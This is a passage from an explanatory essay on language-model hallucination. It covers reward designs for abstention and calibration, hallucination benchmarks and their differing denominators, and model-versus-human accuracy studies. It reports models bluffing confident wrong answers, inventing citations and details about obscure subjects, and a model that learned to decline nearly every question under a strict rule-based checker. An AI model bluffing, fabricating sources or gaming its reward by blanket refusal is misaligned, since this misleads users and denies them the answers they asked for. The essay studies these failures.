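*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites several other studies with similar findings. Kirichenko and co-authors found that training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining. Damani and colleagues also cite OpenAI's own 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, among other sources, as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more.

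Wei and colleagues also tested o3 on their four question sets. It got 66.7% right and 32.7% wrong, so it abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions. The later GPT-5 got 65.1% right and 28.3% wrong, and abstained on about 7%. GPT-5 improved on o3 but still answered most of the questions it couldn't get right.

Another explanation, from the software executive Tim Sanders in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), is that o3 and similar models hallucinate more because they take "more swings at the plate", guessing until they reach a satisfactory answer. This may explain why they produce more candidate answers, but not why they present a weak one instead of abstaining. A reward that treats abstention as failure does explain this.

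Guessing is not an unavoidable result of learning to reason, though, since gpt-5-thinking-mini is a reasoning model that often abstains.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani and colleagues developed a reward for this called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a drop-in replacement for the right-or-wrong reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between *c* and that 1 or 0. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*c*².

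Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model gets the highest average reward when its stated confidence, *c*, equals its chance of being right, *p*. The average reward is 2*pc* − *c*², which equals *p*² − (*c* − *p*)², and the second term is zero when *c* = *p*. The remaining *p*² is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model also gains by choosing that answer.

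If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. The 1 point for being right removes this incentive, but only because the Brier penalty is never greater than 1. With a logarithmic penalty, like the one in pre-training, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the 0 a model would get for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

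Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence. The table shows accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other question sets: right | Six other question sets: calibration error |
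|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an error of 0.37, the same as if it had always stated 100% confidence and been right 63% of the time. Its stated confidence also had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

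Despite its excellent calibration, RLCR had an AUROC of only 0.69 on HotpotQA. By the bell-curve estimate, using this confidence to decide when to abstain would avoid fewer than 30% of the wrong answers while also losing a tenth of the right ones.

The model also wrote more, averaging 249 tokens on HotpotQA instead of 92, because it discussed its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Leaving out the discussion cut the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error to 0.09. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to discuss its uncertainty barely reduced its calibration error, which was still 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning.

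### Longer answers

For long answers such as biographies, Kang and colleagues gave each true claim +2 and each false claim −3. They identified and checked the claims with FActScore, a program that splits a text into claims and compares them with retrieved documents. Running it on every answer during reinforcement learning would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained a reward model to predict its scores.

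This reward model could itself be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. When Kang and colleagues first trained it on texts by GPT-3.5, rather than by the language model they were training, it scored texts about unfamiliar subjects much too high. GPT-3.5's texts probably contained many true statements that the reward model couldn't verify, so it learned to give unverifiable claims high scores, the same problem Schulman described, here in the reward model.

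They fixed it by training the reward model on texts written by Llama 2 7B, the base model it was built from. When Llama 2 7B writes about a subject it has little information on, most of its claims are false, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The table shows the average share of true claims in the final texts.

| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
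| Fine-tuning on examples | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama's texts | 64% | 80% |

A model can easily raise its share of true claims by writing less, since an answer with a single true claim scores 100%. Kang and colleagues therefore also counted the true and false claims. The model trained with the more cautious judge made at least as many true claims as the fine-tuned model and far fewer false ones.

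Some of its answers were vaguer, though. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the fine-tuned model named a town, two sisters and the actresses who play them. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. A reader would probably still prefer this to a fuller plot summary with invented details.

### When the checker is wrong

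Automatic checking can also fail on short answers. Wei and colleagues tried replacing the language model that checked TruthRL's answers with simple rules. The model trained this way learned to decline nearly every question. It gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of CRAG questions, but its published scores imply that it got almost none right.

The likely reason is that simple rules reject correct answers with unexpected wording. In one example from the study, the reference answer states that the singer Lizzo has never won the Grammy for Album of the Year, and the model answered that she had won it 0 times. A strict comparison of the words would mark this wrong, but a language model can recognise that the two answers mean the same thing. If a checker rejects most correct answers, "I don't know" becomes the reply that earns the most reward.

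A checker that accepts false answers rewards bluffing. To guard against inflated results, Wei and colleagues had three different language models grade the final answers. The share of wrong answers was between 18% and 20% with all three, so the improvement doesn't depend on one grader, though all three could make the same mistakes.

### New subjects and larger models

Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, so results on the other datasets show whether the model learned when to abstain in general. The table compares the three-way model with the model that always answered, and gives estimates of how many of the latter's right and wrong answers the three-way model withheld.

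| Question set | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG (used in training) | 10% | 72% |
| Natural Questions (simple facts) | 8% | 41% |
| HotpotQA (combining two facts) | 17% | 68% |
| MuSiQue (several steps) | 50% | 81% |

The training carried over unevenly. On Natural Questions the model still gave most of its wrong answers, and on MuSiQue it withheld half of its right ones. It did much better than R-Tuning on school maths, where it declined only 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right. RLCR was also somewhat less effective on new subjects, where its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Damani and colleagues add that it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers on unfamiliar kinds of question.

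It is less clear how much these rewards would help the largest models. In tests on CRAG with web pages, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 45.1% to 21.5% in a model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 27.1% to 18.2% in one with 32 billion. Larger models already make fewer errors, so training has fewer to correct.

Companies have used at least some of this research. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta kept Llama 3's fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pre-training. Companies also leave part of the problem to their customers. Axios reports that Anthropic's developer guide suggests letting the model answer "I don't know", and that OpenAI's discusses how much accuracy is "good enough". Sanders told Axios that companies have little incentive to show how confident a model is, because "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption."

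Better rewards also can't replace knowledge. Wei and colleagues used TruthRL to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which then averaged 50.9% right answers and 21.0% wrong answers over the four sets. It gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but also about 14 percentage points fewer right ones. A user would be better off with the trained Llama only if a wrong answer did at least about twice as much harm as a right answer did good.

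## How far measured hallucination has fallen

The best models of late 2026 give far fewer wrong answers to hard factual questions than the best models of a year earlier. The size of the drop is hard to determine because published hallucination rates measure different things. Rates published in 2026 range from 1% to 86%, both on the same test, AA-Omniscience.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that matter in paid work rather than trivia, so the test covers 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised the ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about a contract law case on remoteness of damage by specifying a Privy Council case from 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on existing models to make sure the final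 set was hard. The scores therefore measure performance on questions meant for experts and are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary conversation.

Models answer without search and are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The grading is strict in places. If the answer key lists a software version as 1.5.0, "1.5" counts as wrong, though few people would call that a hallucination. But if a model replies that it doesn't know and then suggests two possible names, the reply counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right.

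Two scores come out of this:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly right + wrong + not attempted)

The second formula leaves right answers out of the denominator, so its rate is easy to mistake for the share of all questions a model gets wrong. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives GPT-5.5 a rate of 86%. The model got 57% of the questions right, more than any earlier model, and answered 86% of the remaining 43% wrongly, or about 37% of all questions.

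The 1% rate is from MiniCPM5-1B, the lowest on a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. The model has only about a billion parameters, so it can't store many of the answers. Its rate is low because it declines nearly every question it can't answer, so a low rate alone doesn't mean a model is useful.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is the 22 wrong answers divided by the 32 questions it didn't get right, or 69%. If it then learned the answers to the 10 questions it had declined, it would still give the same 22 wrong answers, but its rate would be 100%.

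### The leaders in late 2026

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for version 1.1 of the test with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Carbon the second lowest, at 11%.

The table shows the rate of wrong answers using three different denominators. The count of answers given excludes partly right answers. The table also includes GPT-5's result on the original version for comparison.

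| Model | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025, original version) | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 5% | 7% | 11% |

The middle column is probably the most useful for someone deciding whether to trust an answer. By this measure, about one in four of Fable 5.1's answers is false, compared with one in 14 of Carbon's.

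Argon makes the fewest false statements of the leading models, but it seems to do so by leaving many questions unanswered. It isn't among the top three by net score, so its net score can't be higher than 46. Combined with its 4% rate, that means it got at most about 48% of the questions right. It was wrong on between 2% and 4% of all questions, and on at least about half it either declined to answer or gave only part of the answer.

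Carbon's lead over Fable 5.1 also depends on the penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might subtract only half a point for a wrong answer, which would give Fable 5.1 a score of 57 and Carbon about 56. If a user wants answers only when the model is at least 90% sure, the matching penalty is 9 points, which would give Carbon about 18 and Fable 5.1 −130.

### More knowledge or more abstention

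These scores aren't quite comparable with the first results, from November 2025, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the test. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that were too easy for models, along with the 600 it had published, which newer models might have seen in training. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and switched to a newer model as the grader.

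Most models score lower on the new version, but Fable 5.1 does not. Its accuracy was 67.2% on the old questions and 68% on the new ones, and its net score rose from 43 to 46. The two versions therefore seem about equally hard for the strongest models.

The original version gives a cleaner comparison. The figures marked "about" and all those in the last column are calculated from other published scores.

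| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 55% | 50% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro gives fewer wrong answers than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, entirely because it knows more. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, both models had an 88% hallucination rate, which means they guessed equally often when they lacked the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro came third for accuracy in November 2025, so it got at most 39% of questions right. Gemini 3 Pro was right far more often, which cut wrong answers from at least 54% of all questions to 39%.

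Google achieved the opposite with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that accuracy barely moved while the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points. Wrong answers fell from 39% of all questions to about 22%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer more often. Among large commercial models, this result comes closest to what Schulman predicted, since the model stopped giving many of its wrong answers and kept nearly all of its right ones. The scores don't show how Google trained it to do this.

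OpenAI's gain between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came from knowledge alone. GPT-5.5 is right much more often, but its hallucination rate is slightly higher than GPT-5's. Anthropic's newer models show a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its shares of right and wrong answers were both about 1.8 points higher than Fable 5's, so its net score was the same.

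Over a longer period, Anthropic's models became much more knowledgeable, but they also guessed more, which offset some of the resulting drop in errors. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score and was wrong on 31% of all questions. Fable 5.1 was wrong on 24%, but would have been wrong on only about 16% if it had kept the older model's hallucination rate of 48%.

These gains in knowledge are not what Sutskever forecast, and they probably owe more to model size than to feedback. In its review of Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the model's gain mainly to accuracy, and noted that among models with published parameters, larger ones generally know more. Jackson and colleagues found no such pattern for hallucination rates, so making a model bigger doesn't reliably make it more likely to abstain.

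The Claude scores also measure a system rather than a single model, because Anthropic's servers can pass a question to another Claude model, such as Opus 4.8, when a safety filter flags it. In the tests of Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

Developers now have a reason to care about abstention, because AA-Omniscience counts towards a mainstream leaderboard. In Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, accuracy on the test has 10% of the weight and the hallucination rate has 5%. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis added the test in the same revision that removed MMLU-Pro, one of the right-or-wrong tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

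The incentive to decline questions rather than answer them wrongly is modest. If Fable 5.1 declined 10 of every 22 questions it now gets wrong, its hallucination rate would fall from 69% to about 38%, and its index score would rise by about 1.6 points. Fable 5.1 led the next model by 3 points in September, on an earlier version of the index.

### Longer answers with sources

Each question in AA-Omniscience has a single short fact as its answer, whereas people often want an explanation and then ask further questions about it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such conversations. Its 950 opening questions include 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One is whether a witness may repeat in court what the defendant said about his travel plans, and another is a request for five Scala programming libraries that do a particular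 job.

A second language model reads the conversation and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues used papers published no later than 2023, so that the models could have seen them in training. Half of these papers are obscure, with 5 to 30 citations, and half are well known, with more than 1,000.

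The citations make the answers checkable. For the first three subjects, the checking works like this:

- A language model splits the answers into separate claims, each with its cited source.
- It searches the web for evidence on each claim, up to five times, and stops when it has enough.
- The program downloads the most promising pages and papers in full and picks out the relevant passages.
- A language model decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.

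A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that fail, out of those the program could extract and check. Answers about programming rarely cite anything, so the judge instead checks the whole reply for invented packages, functions or settings, such as a call to "read_jsonl" in the data library pandas, which has no such function.

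Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, about 60% without search and 30% with it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. To check the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates review ten answers about research, which contained just over 120 claims. At 12 claims per answer, a 30% rate means three or four unsupported claims in each.

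A claim can be true and still count as unsupported, for example if the model gets the title of the source paper wrong. Without search, a model has to recall both the fact and its source. Some of the difference between 60% and 30% must therefore come from more accurate citations rather than fewer false statements.

The more worrying failures misrepresent real sources, so a reader who checks only that the source exists will not notice them. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that described SimpleQA as a test with time-sensitive questions. It cited the right paper, with the right authors and year, but the paper says SimpleQA's answers should not change over time.

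Search makes it easier for a model to cite a source that exists, but Fan and colleagues found that unsupported content remained common even with search. Research papers in PDF form are especially difficult, according to the project's website, HalluHard. One plausible reason is that search results mostly show short extracts, and a model that has seen only the extract may fill in the rest.

The judge makes mistakes. It agreed with the two postgraduates on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while they agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. But even if every disagreement came from the judge rejecting a supported claim, a measured rate of 30% would fall only to about 18%. The check covered only ten answers on one subject, so the judge may do better or worse on law and medicine.

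Hallucinations were more common later in a conversation, because models built on their own earlier mistakes. This is a mild version of the compounding errors LeCun warned about. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning didn't necessarily reduce them further.

The finding on obscure subjects matters most to the argument about training. Models tended to decline questions about subjects the researchers had made up, but they answered questions about real, obscure ones and invented the details. The website calls this a "dangerous middle zone". It fits what Anthropic found inside Claude, where recognising a name can switch off the default refusal even if the model has no other information. A test that used only invented names would make models look much less likely to invent details than they are.

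Fan and colleagues published these results in February 2026, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are now several versions old. Newer models may well do better, but GPT-5.5's results on AA-Omniscience suggest that a stronger model doesn't necessarily guess less.

### What web search changes

Search helps most when the answer is a short fact that appears on some web page. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with search reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, so at most about 5% of its answers are wrong. About 3% of the test's reference answers may themselves be mistaken, which leaves little room for improvement. Without search, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 75% of the same test incorrectly. The two models differ, but few changes in training have made a difference that large.

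FACTS, a set of tests from Google, also has a closed-book part and a search part. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores:

| Model | Right, closed-book questions | Right, search questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two parts use different questions, so the difference between the columns only roughly measures the effect of search. Still, the gap between the best and worst of the three shrinks from 46 points to 11, which suggests that search largely makes up for missing knowledge.

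An accuracy score treats abstentions and false statements alike, so Gemini 3 Pro's overall score of 68.8% doesn't support Hacks/Hackers' conclusion that the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 30.6%, may have answered most of the other questions wrongly or declined to answer most of them.

A model also needs some knowledge to search well. In their announcement of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get useless results. Search also can't help if the pages it finds are false, as with the invented Google update that Perplexity reported.

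### Summaries of a supplied document

The lowest published rates come from tests that give the model all the facts it needs. The company Vectara asks models to summarise a document and counts the summaries that contain something that isn't in it. This measures faithfulness to the document rather than recall.

A blog post, *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate*, gives figures from Vectara's May 2026 leaderboard, which tests how often models hallucinate when summarizing. The best model, Finix S1-32B from the Chinese company Ant Group, had a rate of 1.8%. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano had 3.1%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3% and DeepSeek-V3 6.1%. Small, cheap models do well on this test because it depends more on careful copying than on stored knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 gave three false birthdays for Adam Kalai, yet about 94% of its summaries passed.

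On paper, these rates have not fallen over time. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that Finix S1-32B had a rate of 0.6% in October 2025, a third of its later figure. Vectara probably made its test harder, much as Artificial Analysis did, since the model is unlikely to have become three times worse in seven months. When developers come close to a perfect score, test designers replace the easy material, so a leaderboard can show no progress, or even a decline, while models are improving.

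A low hallucination rate on summaries is also less reassuring when a model summarises many documents. If a law firm had a model summarise 1,000 documents, about 18 of the summaries would contain invented information at a rate of 1.8%, and about 61 would at a rate of 6.1%. The firm would have to read the documents to find out which summaries were affected.

### Developers' own figures

Companies' own published measurements tend to be the most flattering. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the version of GPT-5.5 for quick replies, makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. Fan and colleagues cite another OpenAI result, in which the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers, without using the web. They say the rate is low partly because such tests tend to use topics that websites cover extensively.

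A relative reduction like 52.5% doesn't show how often a model still hallucinates. The rate could have fallen from 40% to 19% or from 2% to just under 1%, a difference that would matter greatly to a nurse checking doses. A model can also make fewer false claims just by giving shorter answers. If it makes half as many claims and the same share of them is false, its hallucinated claims fall by 50% even though it is no more reliable.

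Prompts on which people caught an earlier model's mistakes are useful for finding weaknesses, but they also exaggerate improvement. Suppose two models each make errors at random on 10% of prompts. If a company tests both on only the prompts that the first model got wrong, the first has an error rate of 100% and the second has one of 10%. The second looks ten times better, although the two are equally good.

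Outsiders can't repeat measurements that use private prompts or internal graders. None of the independent results above covers GPT-5.5 Instant, so they neither confirm nor refute the 52.5% figure. Still, given the full GPT-5.5's result on AA-Omniscience, it would be unwise to take that figure as a sign that OpenAI's models have generally stopped guessing. The two results are compatible because everyday prompts mostly concern common facts, which AA-Omniscience is designed to exclude.

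Artificial Analysis is more independent, but it is not completely separate from the companies it tests. For example, Anthropic gave it access to Fable 5.1 before release. But it publishes its formulas, its prompts and a sample of its questions, so others can check its method.

### Why the rates differ so much

The main tests put side by side look like this:

| Test | What counts as a hallucination | Denominator | Help available | Published rate |
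|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara (May 2026) | A summary that adds something | All summaries | The document | 1.8% (Finix S1-32B) to 6.1% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| SimpleQA with search | A wrong short answer | All questions | Web search | At most about 5% (GPT-5-thinking) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | A wrong short answer | Questions not answered correctly | None | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) to about 69% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
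| HalluHard with search | A claim without a source that supports it | Claims that can be checked | Web search | About 30% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| HalluHard without search | The same | The same | None | About 60% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Much of the variation comes from how hard the fact is to find. A model summarising a document has the facts in front of it, and a model with search can usually find a short fact. On AA-Omniscience, a model must answer from its parameters alone, and its designers chose the questions partly because models failed them. HalluHard is hard even with search because the model has to find the right source, read it properly and report it accurately, a dozen times per answer.

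Different denominators explain most of the remaining differences, including the gap between Fable 5.1's rates of 69% and 22%. Comparing rates from two tests is therefore nearly useless unless both use the same kind of question and the same denominator.

Every test in the table, including the easiest, still finds hallucinations, so the claim that models no longer hallucinate, reportedly made by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, is not literally true. It is closest to true for summaries and for simple questions with search, where errors have become rare enough that a casual user might go for days without noticing one. For obscure facts it is plainly wrong. Asked 20 AA-Omniscience questions, Gemini 4 Carbon would still give about one false answer, and Fable 5.1 would give four or five.

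## How models compare with people on factual tasks

A model that still makes false statements may make fewer than a person would. In 2024, systems built on language models did so on some narrow research tasks. Whether models do so more generally depends on who they are compared with and whether that person is allowed to look things up.

### Which human

One AA-Omniscience question is about the heating value of a short ton of coal coke. Most people don't know the answer and would say so. A fuel engineer might remember that it is about 25 million Btu. Anyone with the right reference table can find the figure of 24.8 million Btu in a few minutes.

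Current models answer far more factual questions correctly than an average person working from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of AA-Omniscience questions right across 42 professional topics, and few people could answer more than a handful. But it also gets about 22% wrong, and a person who admitted ignorance on nearly every question would make far fewer false statements.

An expert answering from memory is harder for a model to beat in the expert's own field, but performs like an average person in most of the other 41 fields. Direct evidence is most limited for this comparison, because AA-Omniscience and HalluHard compare models with each other, not with people. More research compares models with people who have sources and time.

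### Two baselines from 2021

The best-known human score for truthfulness comes from one person. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reported that human answers to its questions about common misconceptions were true 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the best model, a version of GPT-3. The human participant answered 250 of the 817 questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each.

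About 15 of the participant's answers counted as false, though some may reflect mistakes in the answer key. A second outside researcher, choosing between a true and a false reference answer, disagreed with the key on 7 of 100 questions. The choice of questions also favoured the participant, because for about half the test Lin and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right but none that the participant found easy.

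A model can give as few false answers as a person and still perform worse. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, the GPT-3 model trained with pure reinforcement learning roughly matched the human participant's 6% of false answers when given the cautious prompt, but only 59% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made a fairer comparison by giving the model and human contractors the same questions and the same text-based web browser. For each question, the best model wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked one. Raters preferred the chosen answer to the contractor's 56% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, and found the two about equally accurate.

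This is good evidence for part of Sutskever's argument. Imitating the contractors shouldn't by itself make a model better than them, so the advantage probably came from the feedback. However, Nakano and colleagues warn that judging a model's accuracy by its citations encourages it to pick passages that look convincing.

The result also didn't carry over to TruthfulQA, where only 75% of WebGPT's answers were true. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

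### Scientists with a week and a library

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, gave people much better conditions. Their test, LitQA2, has 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers, with answers that appear in the body of a paper but not its abstract. The human participants had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science. They had about a week, could use any online tools, and earned $3 to $12 per question depending on how well they did.

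They were compared with PaperQA2, a system in which a language model searches for papers, follows citations and summarises relevant passages before it answers. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66.0% | about 12% | 21.9% | 85.2% |
| Human scientists | 67.7% | about 24% | about 8% | 73.8% |

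PaperQA2 got about as many questions right as the scientists and half as many wrong, because it declined more often. The argument for training models to abstain predicts this kind of result. The scientists' results varied a lot, though, and the best of them probably did as well as PaperQA2. PaperQA2's developers had also used LitQA2 to design the system, but it did about equally well on 101 questions they wrote after most of that work.

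Skarlinski and colleagues then had PaperQA2 write articles about 240 human genes and compared them with Wikipedia's. Experts checked 375 statements without knowing which came from where. The cited source did not support 13.5% of PaperQA2's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Some of those statements were probably true but had the wrong citation. About 7% of PaperQA2's statements and 15% of Wikipedia's contained reasoning errors, such as claiming more than the source does.

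In *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), PhD students and postdocs wrote answers to 108 questions about the research literature in their own fields. They spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer and could use search engines but not language models. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with those from three systems.

| System | Experts preferred the system | Tie | Experts preferred the human |
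|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 32% | 14% | 54% |
| OpenScholar with a small trained model | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% |

These preferences do not measure accuracy, and the OpenScholar systems did especially well on their coverage of the literature. Experts rated GPT-4o's unaided answers as better organised than the human ones, but in a separate check, 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% of those in biomedicine did not exist.

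Both studies support the idea that models can match professionals on factual work, but they provide less evidence about further training. GPT-4o went from losing most comparisons to winning most of them because OpenScholar gave it 45 million papers to search and a routine for revising its drafts. PaperQA2 also used existing models. Training helped OpenScholar's small model, but that model also relied on retrieved papers.

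More recent medical studies suggest that search has reduced invented citations without eliminating them. In a cardiology test, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) found no invented references when each tool listed up to ten. When the researchers requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. Nine of these came from a request for 22 articles on an emerging topic, and all ten appeared after the eleventh reference in their lists.

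*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026) found that every chat tool it tested invented citations, except OpenEvidence, a medical one. An ordinary search of PubMed, the main database of medical papers, doesn't invent citations, though it can miss papers. The PubMed search found 31 relevant papers that none of the chat tools did, while Claude found 21 that only it found.

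### Why human error rates are hard to use

People also make factual errors. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,267 comments from reviews of 217 scientific papers and labelled those that misstated what the paper said. Errors appeared in 4.8% of comments on language-processing papers and 2.5% of those on natural-science papers. AI systems wrote some of the comments, so these rates don't measure human error alone.

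Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 5% of AA-Omniscience questions wrong, almost the same as the first of those rates, but the two rates are barely comparable. A reviewer has the paper at hand and chooses what to comment on, so they can skip a proof that is too difficult and write about the experiments instead. Carbon can't choose its questions and has to answer from memory.

Human rates vary as much as model rates do, and for similar reasons:

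| People and task | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One participant on TruthfulQA, with internet access | A false answer | 6% of questions |
| Scientists on LitQA2, with a week and any tools | A wrong choice | About 24% of questions |
| Authors of Wikipedia's gene articles | A cited source that doesn't support the statement | 24.9% of statements |
| Reviewers of natural-science papers, some of them AI | A misstatement of the paper | 2.5% of comments |

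It would be unreasonable to conclude that scientists are ten times less reliable when they answer questions than when they review papers. A fair comparison of models and people needs the same questions, comparable tools and graders who don't know whose answer they are marking.

Even a large study can't show whether a model is worse than a person without human results to compare against. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for example, a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's.

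The 45% isn't a hallucination rate, because a missing attribution counts as a problem even if every statement is true. According to The Sofia Globe's *Study*, the figure for major accuracy problems was 20%, which includes outdated information as well as invented details. The assistants also seem to have improved. ASIS International reports that significant problems fell to 37% from the 51% the BBC found in February 2025.

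The study had no human baseline, since no journalists answered the same questions for other journalists to mark blind. The assistants probably did worse than good journalists would have, because a newspaper with major accuracy problems in a fifth of its stories would soon be in trouble, but the size of the gap is unknown.

### Amodei's claim

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it depended on how you measure it, but he suspected that models probably hallucinate less than humans, though "in more surprising ways". He was arguing that hallucination would not stop Anthropic from reaching human-level AI, according to Business Ghana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, a copy of TechCrunch's report.

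Business Today (2025) adds that Amodei defined hallucination as "confidently saying something that's wrong" and mentioned internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat people on factual quizzes. That may well be true, but whoever has memorised the most has an advantage on a quiz. A person who knew less could still make fewer false statements by leaving most questions blank.

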